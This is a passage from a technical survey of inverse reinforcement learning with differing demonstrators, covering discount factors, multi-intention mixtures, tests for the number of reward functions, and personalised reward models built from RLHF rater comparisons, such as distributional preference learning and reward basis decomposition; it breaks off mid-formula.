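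This holds for any two demonstrators with a common transition rule and a reward that can depend on both state and action. The equations involve their value functions only through V₁ − V₂ and γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂. When γ₁ and γ₂ differ, these two quantities can take any values, so if one unequal pair of discount factors fits, they all do. The test has only |S| − 1 fewer conditions when the horizons may differ than when they are assumed equal. The larger loss is in identification, because the reward depends on the discount factors, which cannot be determined from two people's behaviour.

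An unknown temperature creates more ambiguity in this small example. Suppose C has the same reward as A and B, a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.455. The Q-values of the three strokes then give choice probabilities of exactly 20%, 60% and 20%. So C may like slicing, or may be a steadier player who looks a moderate distance ahead. A strategy reward like MSRD's would describe C as liking to slice, while a precision parameter like IRLEED's would describe C as steadier.

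A larger problem could usually separate these explanations. One unknown temperature ratio uses one condition, which would leave 200 of the 201 conditions in the case with 100 states and 4 actions. The rally has so few conditions to spare because each player's mix of strokes is the same in both positions, so the second position adds no information. But the test becomes weak if the temperature can vary from state to state, as it might for a player who is steady in defence and erratic in attack, or if each player can have arbitrary beliefs about T.

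### Learning the horizons as well as the reward

More demonstrators can help recover unknown discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share a reward and differ only in how far ahead they plan. The shared reward depends only on the state an action leads to, which is more restrictive than a reward for each state and action. K experts then give K|S||A| equations in (K + 1)|S| unknowns, so each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns.

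When experts act soft-optimally, the method searches over sets of discount factors and, for each set, looks for a common reward that reproduces every expert's behaviour. In the smallest test, an agent chooses among three routes. One is likely to lead straight to a final reward of 10, and the other two collect a smaller reward on the way, though one of these two often fails to move the agent at all.

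With two experts, every unequal pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, much as in the rally between A and B. About 40% of these rewards still generalised badly, producing policies that lost more than half of the attainable value when the researchers changed the transition probabilities.

With three experts, only the true set of discount factors fitted on a grid with steps of 0.01. Yao and colleagues take this and similar results in two larger domains as a sign that several experts make both the reward and the horizons identifiable in practice. The evidence from the smallest test is weaker than it looks, because only the starting state offers a real choice, between three actions, so three experts supply at most six independent numbers. These must determine three discount factors and at least three differences between state rewards. Other sets of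 discount factors probably fit equally well but fall between the grid points.

The estimates in that test were indeed some way off, although the method put the experts in the right order.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True discount factor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Estimated discount factor | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Yao and colleagues point out that their algorithm also enlarges the set of possible answers by accepting approximate matches. The order of the discount factors may be enough to tell which doctor takes the longer view, but predicting behaviour after a change in delays requires their values.

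### Keeping every reward that the demonstrators allow

All of these tests assume a particular model of how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid this by asking only how bad each demonstrator could be. The modeller declares a bound εₖ for demonstrator k (a number here, not IRLEED's bias), and the method keeps every reward r for which

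(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ for every k

This is the feasible reward set. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to one over all states and actions, since otherwise scaling them down would satisfy any bound. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same.

The central theorem shows that no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal, because demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge can rule out different wrong rewards. If each reward under which the truly optimal policy would do badly is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's constraint, that policy must be nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The theorem also requires the declared bounds to be nearly tight, but loose enough not to exclude the true reward.

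Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that each carry an agent from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the other 19. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
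| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because it fitted the average behaviour, in which 19 out of 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. The feasible set could combine what the demonstrators knew. However, the comparison model used the same fixed precision for everyone and no individual biases, so the result does not show how well IRLEED would have performed. The feasible-set method also needs the bounds εₖ, which are rarely available outside a simulation. The researchers suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown.

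A feasible set also cannot be used to rule out a common reward. A reward that is the same for every state and action makes every policy optimal, so it is always in the set, however much the demonstrators disagree. Suppose one driver always turns left and another always turns right, each by preference, and the modeller treats both as optimal. The only normalised reward that satisfies both constraints gives 0.5 to each turn, which implies that both drivers are indifferent, although neither is.

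Kim and colleagues select an informative reward from the set by maximising the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a deliberately poor baseline policy. A modeller could also use this gap to check whether demonstrators share a goal. For the two drivers, with a baseline that turns at random, the largest possible gap is zero. If two groups in a real dataset each have a large gap separately, but the gap shrinks sharply when they are combined, the groups probably don't share a goal, or the declared bounds are too tight.

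## Unlabelled demonstrations: choosing the number of reward functions

Checking for a common goal is easiest when the groups are already labelled, as with Rust's four makes of bus. Many datasets have no labels. A set of recorded drives may come from commuters, couriers and tourists, with no record of which drives are whose. Multi-intention IRL assumes that there are K reward functions and that each trajectory comes from one of them. The modeller has to infer the rewards, which trajectory came from which reward, and often K. The latent context is a label with K possible values instead of PEMIRL's continuous z, and K = 1 is the shared reward.

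This is a mixture model. If type k accounts for a share ρₖ of the trajectories and follows the policy πₖ, the probability of the actions in a trajectory is

Σₖ ρₖ Πₜ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

The product runs over every step, so a single type has to account for the whole trajectory.

### Expectation-maximisation

If the modeller knew which trajectories belonged together, they could run ordinary IRL on each group. If they knew the rewards, they could work out the groups. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

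1. For each trajectory i, compute the probability qᵢₖ that it belongs to type k. This is ρₖ Πₜ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ), divided by the same quantity summed over all types.
2. Set each share ρₖ to the average of qᵢₖ, and refit reward k to all the trajectories, weighting trajectory i by qᵢₖ.

Suppose two equally common types turn left 62% and 38% of the time. A driver who turns left 7 times out of 10 has an 88% probability of belonging to the first type, so 88% of that driver's weight goes to the first reward and 12% to the second. A full round of EM never lowers the likelihood if the refitting is exact, but EM can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so trying several starting points is sensible.

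Fitting K rewards also multiplies the identification problem, since each reward is identified only up to its own arbitrary function of the state. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, a program that combines EM with adversarial IRL, deals with this by requiring an "exit" action that earns zero reward for every type and leads to a final state worth zero. This requirement makes the rewards comparable only if quitting is worth the same to every type. In a simulation of serialised-story readers with two true types, the program assigned 89.5% of the trajectories to the correct type. The user still has to supply K, and the documentation recommends other methods when a single reward is defensible or when each person appears only once or very briefly.

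### Letting the data choose K

A Dirichlet process is a prior distribution over groupings that puts no limit on the number of groups. If n trajectories already have groups, the next one joins a group that has nₖ members with probability nₖ/(n + c) and starts a new group with probability c/(n + c), where c is a constant called the concentration. Fitting combines these prior probabilities with how well each group's reward explains each trajectory. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes how Choi and Kim applied this prior to IRL. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues extended it to neural-network rewards and reported benefits from inferring the number of intentions instead of fixing it.

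The modeller still has to choose c. With c = 1, the expected number of types under the prior is 3.6 for 20 trajectories and 7.5 for 1,000, and the prior probability that all 20 trajectories share one type is 5%. With c = 0.1, that probability is 71%. The data can outweigh either prior, but when they provide little information about K, the answer will depend heavily on c.

The prior can also determine what an extra type looks like. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, fitted three and then four bell curves to a set of enzyme measurements. Under one prior, the fourth curve came from splitting the largest group, with 61% of the data, into overlapping groups of 38% and 23%. Under another, it described a group with only 1.2% of the data. The three-curve fit and both four-curve fits gave much the same overall distribution, and the authors found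 it hard to decide which was best.

A cruder approach is to start with too many types and merge some of them. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024), which infers a radar's changing tasks, does this by merging rewards that lead to similar behaviour. Comparing behaviour is better than comparing rewards, because different rewards can produce identical policies. But the analyst has to choose how similar the behaviour must be before two rewards are merged, and this threshold effectively determines the final K.

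### Twenty demonstrators with no types

Suppose 20 demonstrators each choose between left and right 10 times, and every choice is a fair coin toss. A typical result looks like this:

| Times the demonstrator chose left | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrators | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If we sort the demonstrators by how many times they chose left and split them into halves, the lower half chose left 38% of the time and the upper half 62%. With α = 1, IRL would infer that one type prefers the right by 0.49 units and the other prefers the left by the same amount. No demonstrator has either preference, and when they make new choices, both halves go back to choosing left 50% of the time.

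| | Score on the original choices (nats) | Score on new choices (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Two types from sorting | −0.664 | −0.723 |

The simplest way to catch this is to look at the spread. If everyone chooses left with probability 0.5, the counts should have a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The average squared distance from 5 in the table is 2.2, so the demonstrators differ slightly less than expected by chance. If there were real types who chose left 38% and 62% of the time, the expected variance would be 3.8.

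EM does better than sorting here because it assigns each demonstrator partly to both types. Starting from 38% and 62%, one round moves the two rates to 42% and 58%. As they approach 50%, each round multiplies the remaining gap by about 0.88 (the observed variance of 2.2 divided by 2.5), so the two types eventually merge. If the variance had been above 2.5, the factor would have been above 1 and EM would have settled on two distinct types. Chance alone pushes the variance above 2.5 in nearly half of such datasets, so finding two types with EM is still weak evidence that two exist.

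The spread is also a weak test when records are short. Chance produces a variance above about 3.9 in 5% of datasets this size, so real types at 38% and 62% would go undetected more than half the time. With 40 choices per demonstrator, the same types would give an expected variance of 32.5, compared with 10 from chance, and would be easy to detect.

### Testing one reward against two

Rust could use a likelihood-ratio test because the company's records put each bus in a group. The test doesn't allow for groups determined by the behaviour itself, as the sorted halves were. For those halves, twice the gain in log-likelihood is 11.6. Against a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, that gives a p-value below 0.001, which would be very strong evidence for two types that don't exist.

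Using the proper mixture likelihood removes this mistake, but the chi-squared distribution may still be wrong. It is valid when the simpler model is an interior point of the larger one and every parameter is well defined. A two-type model reduces to one type if the second type's share is zero. Zero is the lowest value a share can take, so the estimate can only err upwards, and if nobody belongs to the second type, its reward can be anything. *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018) describes both problems in a genetic test of one group against two. The model also reduces to one type if both rewards are equal, which leaves the share undefined. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of such cases, notes that without extra conditions the limiting distribution of the test statistic can diverge.

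A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulation. Celeux and colleagues credit the idea for mixtures to McLachlan in 1987. For IRL it would go like this:

1. Fit one reward and two rewards to the real data, and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic.
2. Use the fitted single reward to simulate a dataset with the same number of demonstrators, the same starting states and trajectories of similar length.
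3. Fit both models to the simulated data in exactly the same way, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the fraction of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

In the coin-tossing example, simulated demonstrators sorted into halves also give a statistic of about 11.5 on average, so the p-value rises from below 0.001 to nearly 0.5. The bootstrap works because it repeats the sorting and so reproduces any false types the sorting creates.

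*Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proves, for the mixtures it studies, that the bootstrap gives the right critical values in large samples. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) suggests testing one type against two, then two against three, and stopping at the first test that does not reject, though it warns that a good approximation isn't guaranteed. Celeux and colleagues add that the p-value is biased because the simulated data come from an estimated model. A second layer of simulation can correct this bias but is extremely slow. Even one layer requires refitting the IRL model hundreds of times, which is feasible for a small grid but unattractive for a neural network.

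Many researchers therefore use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead:

BIC = −2ℓ + v log n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, v the number of parameters and n the sample size. Lower is better, so an extra type must improve the fit by more than the penalty for its parameters. BIC has the same problem with undefined parameters as the likelihood-ratio test, although it still finds the true number in the long run for some mixtures. Celeux and colleagues warn that on real data it has a marked tendency to choose many components, sometimes the largest number considered. If no mixture of the assumed kind is exactly right, as is certainly the case for the reward models in IRL, each extra component can keep reducing the misfit. It is also unclear whether n should count demonstrators or decisions. For 20 people with 10 choices each, log n is 3.0 if n counts people and 5.3 if it counts choices.

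Testing on held-out trajectories takes less computation than the bootstrap and is closer to what the modeller wants to know. In the coin-tossing example, the false types predict new choices with an average log-likelihood of −0.723 per choice, worse than the −0.693 from giving each option a probability of one half.

However, neither method can distinguish a second reward from an omitted covariate. If nobody had recorded the rain in the two-driver example, drivers simulated from a single reward would differ far less than the real ones, and the bootstrap would correctly reject a single reward that ignores rain. A two-reward model would also predict new trips better for as long as the drivers kept their shifts. The next step is to add any plausible missing covariates to both the one-reward and two-reward models and test again.

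### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents CoMI-IRL, a method that groups similar trajectories before learning a reward for each group. Researchers don't have to specify K, the number of reward functions, and they can inspect the groups before any reward learning takes place.

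A neural network turns each trajectory into 32 numbers. The team trained it by passing every trajectory through twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and adjusting it to place the two outputs close together and the outputs of different trajectories far apart. They did the same with short segments, so that segments of one trajectory end up near each other. They then linked each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the links form disconnected groups, each group is a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm divides the graph of links into clusters, and the team chose the settings whose clusters changed least under small adjustments.

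They tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. The Reacher arm had six targets to reach, and the Pusher arm had six places to push an object. The Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah each had three tasks: moving forwards, moving backwards and staying balanced. A separately trained expert supplied 100 demonstrations of each task. The main comparison was Ess-InfoGAIL, a version of InfoGAIL that needs K in advance and a few labelled demonstrations. They ran it with K set to 3, 6 and 12. When K was too small, they removed the labels for half the tasks but kept all the unlabelled demonstrations. When K was too large, they duplicated labels.

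The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match the true tasks. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| | Reacher (6 tasks) | Pusher (6) | Walker (3) | Hopper (3) | HalfCheetah (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
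| CoMI-IRL, K inferred | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On every robot, Ess-InfoGAIL scored best when given the right K, and CoMI-IRL matched or beat it without knowing K. Some of the penalty for a large K is automatic, since splitting three tasks into 12 equal clusters gives an index of only 0.30 even if no cluster mixes tasks. But Ess-InfoGAIL scored well below 0.30 on all three robots with three tasks, so it was also mixing tasks. Pusher and Hopper were fairly easy, since k-means with the right K grouped their raw trajectories perfectly.

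A wrong K matters less when clustering is separate from reward learning. Mone and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one, which ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy and is 0 for equivalent rewards. On Pusher, k-means followed by adversarial IRL gave distances of 0.43 with three clusters, 0.35 with the correct six and 0.37 with 12. Too few clusters force one reward to cover two goals, while too many mostly just leave each reward with less data. A modeller who only wants usable rewards may therefore prefer to err on the high side, but this is a bad choice for anyone who wants to claim that the demonstrators have K different aims.

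The fewest true rewards in any of these tests was two, in an experiment that started with some of the tasks and added the rest later. After the additions, CoMI-IRL split the three tasks into four or five clusters on each of the walking, hopping and running robots. So it sometimes finds too many types, and nobody has reported how it behaves when there is only one true reward.

A method can also infer too few reward functions. The team tried an earlier Bayesian method that infers K, simplified because the full version would have needed about 50 hours per iteration. The simplified version found only one component for Reacher in all five runs, even though the data contained six targets. A fitted K of 1 may therefore mean that the method failed to separate the demonstrators, much as PEMIRL failed to recover the planted sailing styles.

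### Why a behavioural cluster may not be a reward

CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters for Reacher instead of six because it split each target's demonstrations by which way the arm's elbow bent. The index of 0.63 is almost exactly what 12 unmixed clusters should score. Mone and colleagues present the split as an advantage because it lets a user choose which way the elbow should bend. As a description of behaviour, the split is a real discovery that Ess-InfoGAIL missed.

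There are twice as many clusters as true rewards. The true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target, not on the position of the elbow. Learning a separate reward for each cluster made the learned rewards depend on the elbow as well, and they were further from the true rewards (0.71) than those Ess-InfoGAIL learned with six codes (0.62). Taking the larger of the two rewards for each target reduced this error to 0.54, but doing so requires knowing which clusters share a target.

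There were only six Reacher experts, one for each target, so each expert must have produced both elbow positions. This is the closest the study comes to a test with one true reward, and it gave two clusters. The earlier argument that different policies imply different rewards does not apply here, because two clusters of trajectories can come from the same policy. One policy can produce very different trajectories, either by chance or because the arm starts in a different position.

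A likelihood-based mixture is less likely to make this mistake. If one soft-optimal policy generated all the trajectories, extra types cannot raise the expected log-likelihood, although they may fit a finite sample slightly better. CoMI-IRL does not test whether a single reward would explain two clusters equally well. Its training may even encourage the split, because it pulls segments of the same trajectory together, and an elbow that stays bent one way is an easy feature to match them on.

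Different rewards can also produce trajectories in the same cluster. If two drivers are heading for different shops on the same street, their trips will look identical until one of them stops. So separate clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for different rewards. Where the data identify the demonstrators, a simple check is whether each person's trajectories stay in one cluster. If everyone contributes to both clusters in similar proportions, the clusters reflect variation in each person's behaviour and give no reason to think that people differ.

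The true number of reward functions, K, depends on what the state includes. The six Reacher clusters were correct, but the researchers had hidden the target's location from the learner, as in PEMIRL's maze. Adding the target's two coordinates to the state would have reduced K from six to one.

### Mice that switch between intentions

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, applied a mixture to real animals. An animal's intention can change during a trajectory, since a mouse may be thirsty at first and tired later. The model therefore has a reward for each intention and a table of probabilities for switching between intentions at each step. EM estimates both. A simpler mixture that ignores time tends to create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them, whereas the transition probabilities can capture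 that intentions usually persist.

For each intention, inverse Q-learning calculates the reward from the action probabilities by solving a set of linear equations. The method differs slightly from the soft-optimal model because it assumes that the animal chooses noisily now but values the future as if it would then always choose the best action.

The team first used a simulated grid where the agent had two policies, one for continuing to a goal and one for giving up and returning to the start. Their method predicted the agent's behaviour better than dynamic IRL, an earlier method in which the reward changes smoothly over time, even when both methods had just one intention. Some of the advantage therefore came from a better way of solving for the reward.

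The next data came from thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth of 127 points with water at one of them. Two intentions gave the best BIC, although the likelihood on test data kept rising as the team added more. The intention they labelled "thirsty", in which the mice headed for the water, dominated early in each trajectory, and the one they labelled "tired" gradually took over. The labels suggest a shared reward that depends on how much the mouse has drunk and how long it has been active. A researcher could measure both, add them to the state and check whether a second intention still improves the predictions.

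In the last experiment, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The state recorded the last three choices and whether each was correct. Models with several intentions predicted test data substantially better than models with one, and both two and three intentions were reasonable according to BIC. The team chose three "for biological interpretability".

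| Intention | What the mouse tends to do | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a success and switches after an error | 86% |
| Win-stay | Stays after a success and chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened last time | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that setting K by hand lets researchers choose how detailed the description is. That is reasonable if the intentions are a summary of behaviour, but it means the number three is not a finding about mice. The better prediction is stronger evidence, since it shows that one fixed reward for this state leaves something out.

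The state could be leaving out memory of earlier trials. Each trial has four combinations of choice and outcome, so three trials give 64 possible states and four would give 256. The team stopped at three because longer histories overfitted the data, not because mice forget everything older. Two mice that want only water and have had the same last three trials may still react differently to an error if one remembers a long run of successes and the other has just found the water at a new spout. An intention that persists from trial to trial can carry that older information. Adding a compact summary to the state, such as the success rate over the last 15 trials, would test this without increasing the number of states nearly as much as longer histories do. If the second and third intentions then stopped improving the predictions, the model would have needed a longer history rather than more reward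 functions.

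## Raters of language-model answers: testing for lasting differences between people

Researchers can ask people, unlike mice, which of two outcomes they prefer. Developers of language models rely on such questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a rater reads a prompt and two possible answers, then picks the better one. The developers fit a reward to many thousands of these choices and train the language model to produce answers that score highly on it.

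The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If s is the prompt and a and b are the answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(s,a)) / ( exp(r(s,a)) + exp(r(s,b)) )

This is the soft-optimal policy for a single choice between two actions with α = 1, so an answer whose reward is 2.2 units higher is preferred 90% of the time. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine the reward only up to an added function of the prompt.

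A rater's choice doesn't affect anything later, so planning horizons and transition rules no longer matter, but unrecorded circumstances, carelessness, chance and taste still do. The modeller again has to choose between a shared reward r(s,a) and a personal one r(s,a,z), where z now describes a rater.

### What a single reward does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward, such as the rater's identity, the instructions or the day of the week. They proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. As a voting rule, Borda count gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked lower on a ballot.

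Fitting adjusts each answer's reward until the model predicts as many wins for it as the data contain. When answers face the same opponents, a higher reward means more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards rank the answers by their number of wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a reward that can take any value for each answer.

Borda count can give a surprising winner. In this example from the paper, three groups of raters always choose the answer they value more.

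| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Wins against the other two answers | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Most raters prefer a to b, and most prefer a to c. But b beats c in 90% of comparisons, which raises b's win rate above a's. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives rewards of 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c, so the model predicts that 46% of raters prefer a to b, although 60% do. If c, which only a tenth of raters like best, were not in the dataset, a would come first.

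Giving everyone b produces an average value of 2.8, compared with 6 for giving everyone a and 7.1 for giving each group its favourite. Of the 4.3 units lost relative to giving each group its favourite, only 1.1 come from giving everyone the same answer, and the other 3.2 come from the way Bradley–Terry fitting combines the comparisons.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like a best claimed to prefer c to b, the win rates would become 60% for a, 35% for b and 55% for c, and a would win.

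A different fitting method cannot always recover the loss, because anonymous comparisons do not record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Suppose all raters value answer a at 0, while half value answer b at 3 and half at −1. Then b is better on average. If the halves instead value b at 1 and −3, a is better on average. Half of the raters choose b in both cases, so the data are identical.

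Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grants care much more, but their comparisons count the same as everyone else's.

A shared reward avoids this problem in some datasets with hidden context. If hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer's value, the Borda order generally matches the order of average values.

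### A distribution of rewards for each answer

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, a method they call distributional preference learning (DPL). In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and the probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An answer that reliably beats weaker answers and loses to stronger ones gets a narrow distribution. One that wins about half its comparisons against strong and weak answers alike gets a wide one. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

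They summarise a dataset by the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between answers:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] )

A low r² suggests a lot of hidden context. This was tested on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness.

| Comparisons used for training | r², normal version | r², ten-value version |
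|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the standard hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of DPL detected the mixture, but r² depends heavily on the version. For the helpfulness comparisons alone, one version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other attributes 37%. So r² is useful for comparing datasets with the same version, but a single value means little.

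The mixture also affected safety. The team collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour). A single reward trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a reward trained only on harmlessness. Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its DPL distribution reduced that share from 25% to 20% with the normal version and to 13% with the ten-value version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

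### Why a spread is not a lasting difference

DPL does not use raters' identities, so it cannot show that people differ consistently. If raters split evenly between formal and casual answers, half of them might always prefer formal answers, or everyone might choose according to mood. The pooled comparisons would look the same in both cases, and DPL would fit the same distributions.

We can tell these cases apart by asking each rater for a second comparison. Two choices by the same rater always agree if tastes are fixed and agree half the time if everyone follows a passing mood. If half the raters choose formal answers 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time, the two choices agree 68% of the time.

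The hidden context in the Anthropic data was the standard for judging answers, which is not a trait of the rater. The same person could apply the helpfulness standard one day and the harmlessness standard the next. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim that hidden context is always a trait of the rater, and their definition includes noisy judgement and unrecorded circumstances. A wide distribution is therefore not enough by itself to justify giving each rater a personal reward.

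DPL also treats the rewards of the two answers in a comparison as independent. A rater who likes long answers will value both answers more if both are long, and independent distributions cannot represent this correlation.

### A population reward and a deviation for each rater

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used data that identify the rater. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), starts from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(s,a). The reward for rater u is

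r_u(s,a) = e(s,a)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

V contains K reward directions shared by all raters, each a set of weights on the 4,096 numbers. The population weights w̄ set how much each direction counts for everyone, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. The method fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together by Bradley–Terry likelihood, with separate penalties on the size of the population reward and of the deviations. As in MSRD, the penalty on deviations favours putting whatever raters share into the population reward.

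The team set every δ_u to zero after fitting and measured accuracy on unseen comparisons again to see what the deviations contribute. If anything, this test overstates their contribution, because the population part was fitted alongside them and might have been more accurate if fitted alone.

The study used two public datasets. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the study used 1,029 of them, with a median of 15 test comparisons each. Community Alignment has feedback from 15,000 people in five countries, and the study used 200 English-language raters, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

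On Community Alignment, RBD's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points above the existing reward model's 64.0%. Setting the deviations to zero changed RBD's accuracy by only 0.07 points, well within the variation between runs, so the whole gain came from the shared reward. Removing the penalty on deviations made no difference, and neither did looking only at raters with at least 200 comparisons. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one rater predicted another rater's choices about as well as the second rater's own reward did.

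The team also fitted the shared parts to 140 raters, froze them, and learned a deviation for each of 60 new raters.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Accuracy, population reward only | Accuracy with a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal deviations never helped, and with only five comparisons they mostly fitted noise.

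A shared-reward control can also expose errors in the data. The code that came with LoRe, an earlier personalised method, stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers. A model could therefore pick the winner from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as the existing reward model's. A single reward trained on the faulty files could have exploited the same punctuation, and a similarly high score would have shown that LoRe's personal weights were not responsible for the 98%.

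Each real rater's total reward was almost the same as the population reward, so there was little in the deviations to interpret. The team therefore interpreted personal rewards only for artificial raters with known tastes. Even then, RBD matched only about half of these raters to their own taste rather than someone else's.

Naming a deviation would be risky in any case. The columns of V have no individual meaning, because they can be mixed without changing any prediction if the weights are adjusted to match. The team defined concepts by asking a language model to write contrasting answers, and the results depended on which model wrote them. Answers from two models gave directions for "repetition" that were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25. The same deviation could therefore look like a liking for repetition when measured against one direction and a dislike of it when measured against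 the other.

### How much the missing gain can rule out

Eldagla and colleagues planted differences between raters to check that RBD could find them. With 60 artificial raters, personal rewards predicted 91% of unseen choices, compared with 52% for a single reward. They then planted opposite preferences in two groups of raters in PRISM's real data. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

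However, the preference planted in PRISM was very strong. It was half as large as the typical difference between two answers in the 4,096-number representation. An ordinary difference has a component along a random direction of only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. When the team planted the preference along a random direction, it was therefore about 32 times the usual variation along that direction. They report no results for weaker planted preferences, so although RBD can evidently detect one this strong, the weakest it can detect is unknown. The team acknowledge that the real data may contain weaker preferences or preferences encoded differently.

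Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because it changes only when a personal reward reverses a prediction. Suppose one rater prefers the warmer answer 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. A shared reward and two personal rewards would both predict the warmer answer every time, so either approach would be 75% accurate, averaged over the two raters. The personal rewards would still raise the held-out log-likelihood from −0.562 to −0.499 nats, a 6.5% gain in the geometric mean probability of the actual choices. Comparing the held-out log-likelihood of RBD with and without its deviations would therefore be a more sensitive test.

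Differences can also be detectable in a population but nearly useless for predicting one person's choices. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 15 pairs of a long and a short answer, and that half of them choose the long answer 55% of the time and half 45%. The variance between raters in the number of long answers chosen would be 14% higher than expected by chance, an excess of about three standard errors. But predicting a rater's next choice from the majority of their 15 choices would be right only 51.5% of the time. RBD's task is even harder because it must find the relevant feature as well as each rater's taste for it.

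### When training ignores the rater variable

RBD fits each deviation directly. Other methods use a neural network to infer a rater variable z from a few comparisons, much as PEMIRL infers a context from a trajectory. Training may then leave z unused. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this problem in an earlier method called Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which maximises

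E [ log P(choice | z) ] − β KL( q(z|D) ‖ p(z) )

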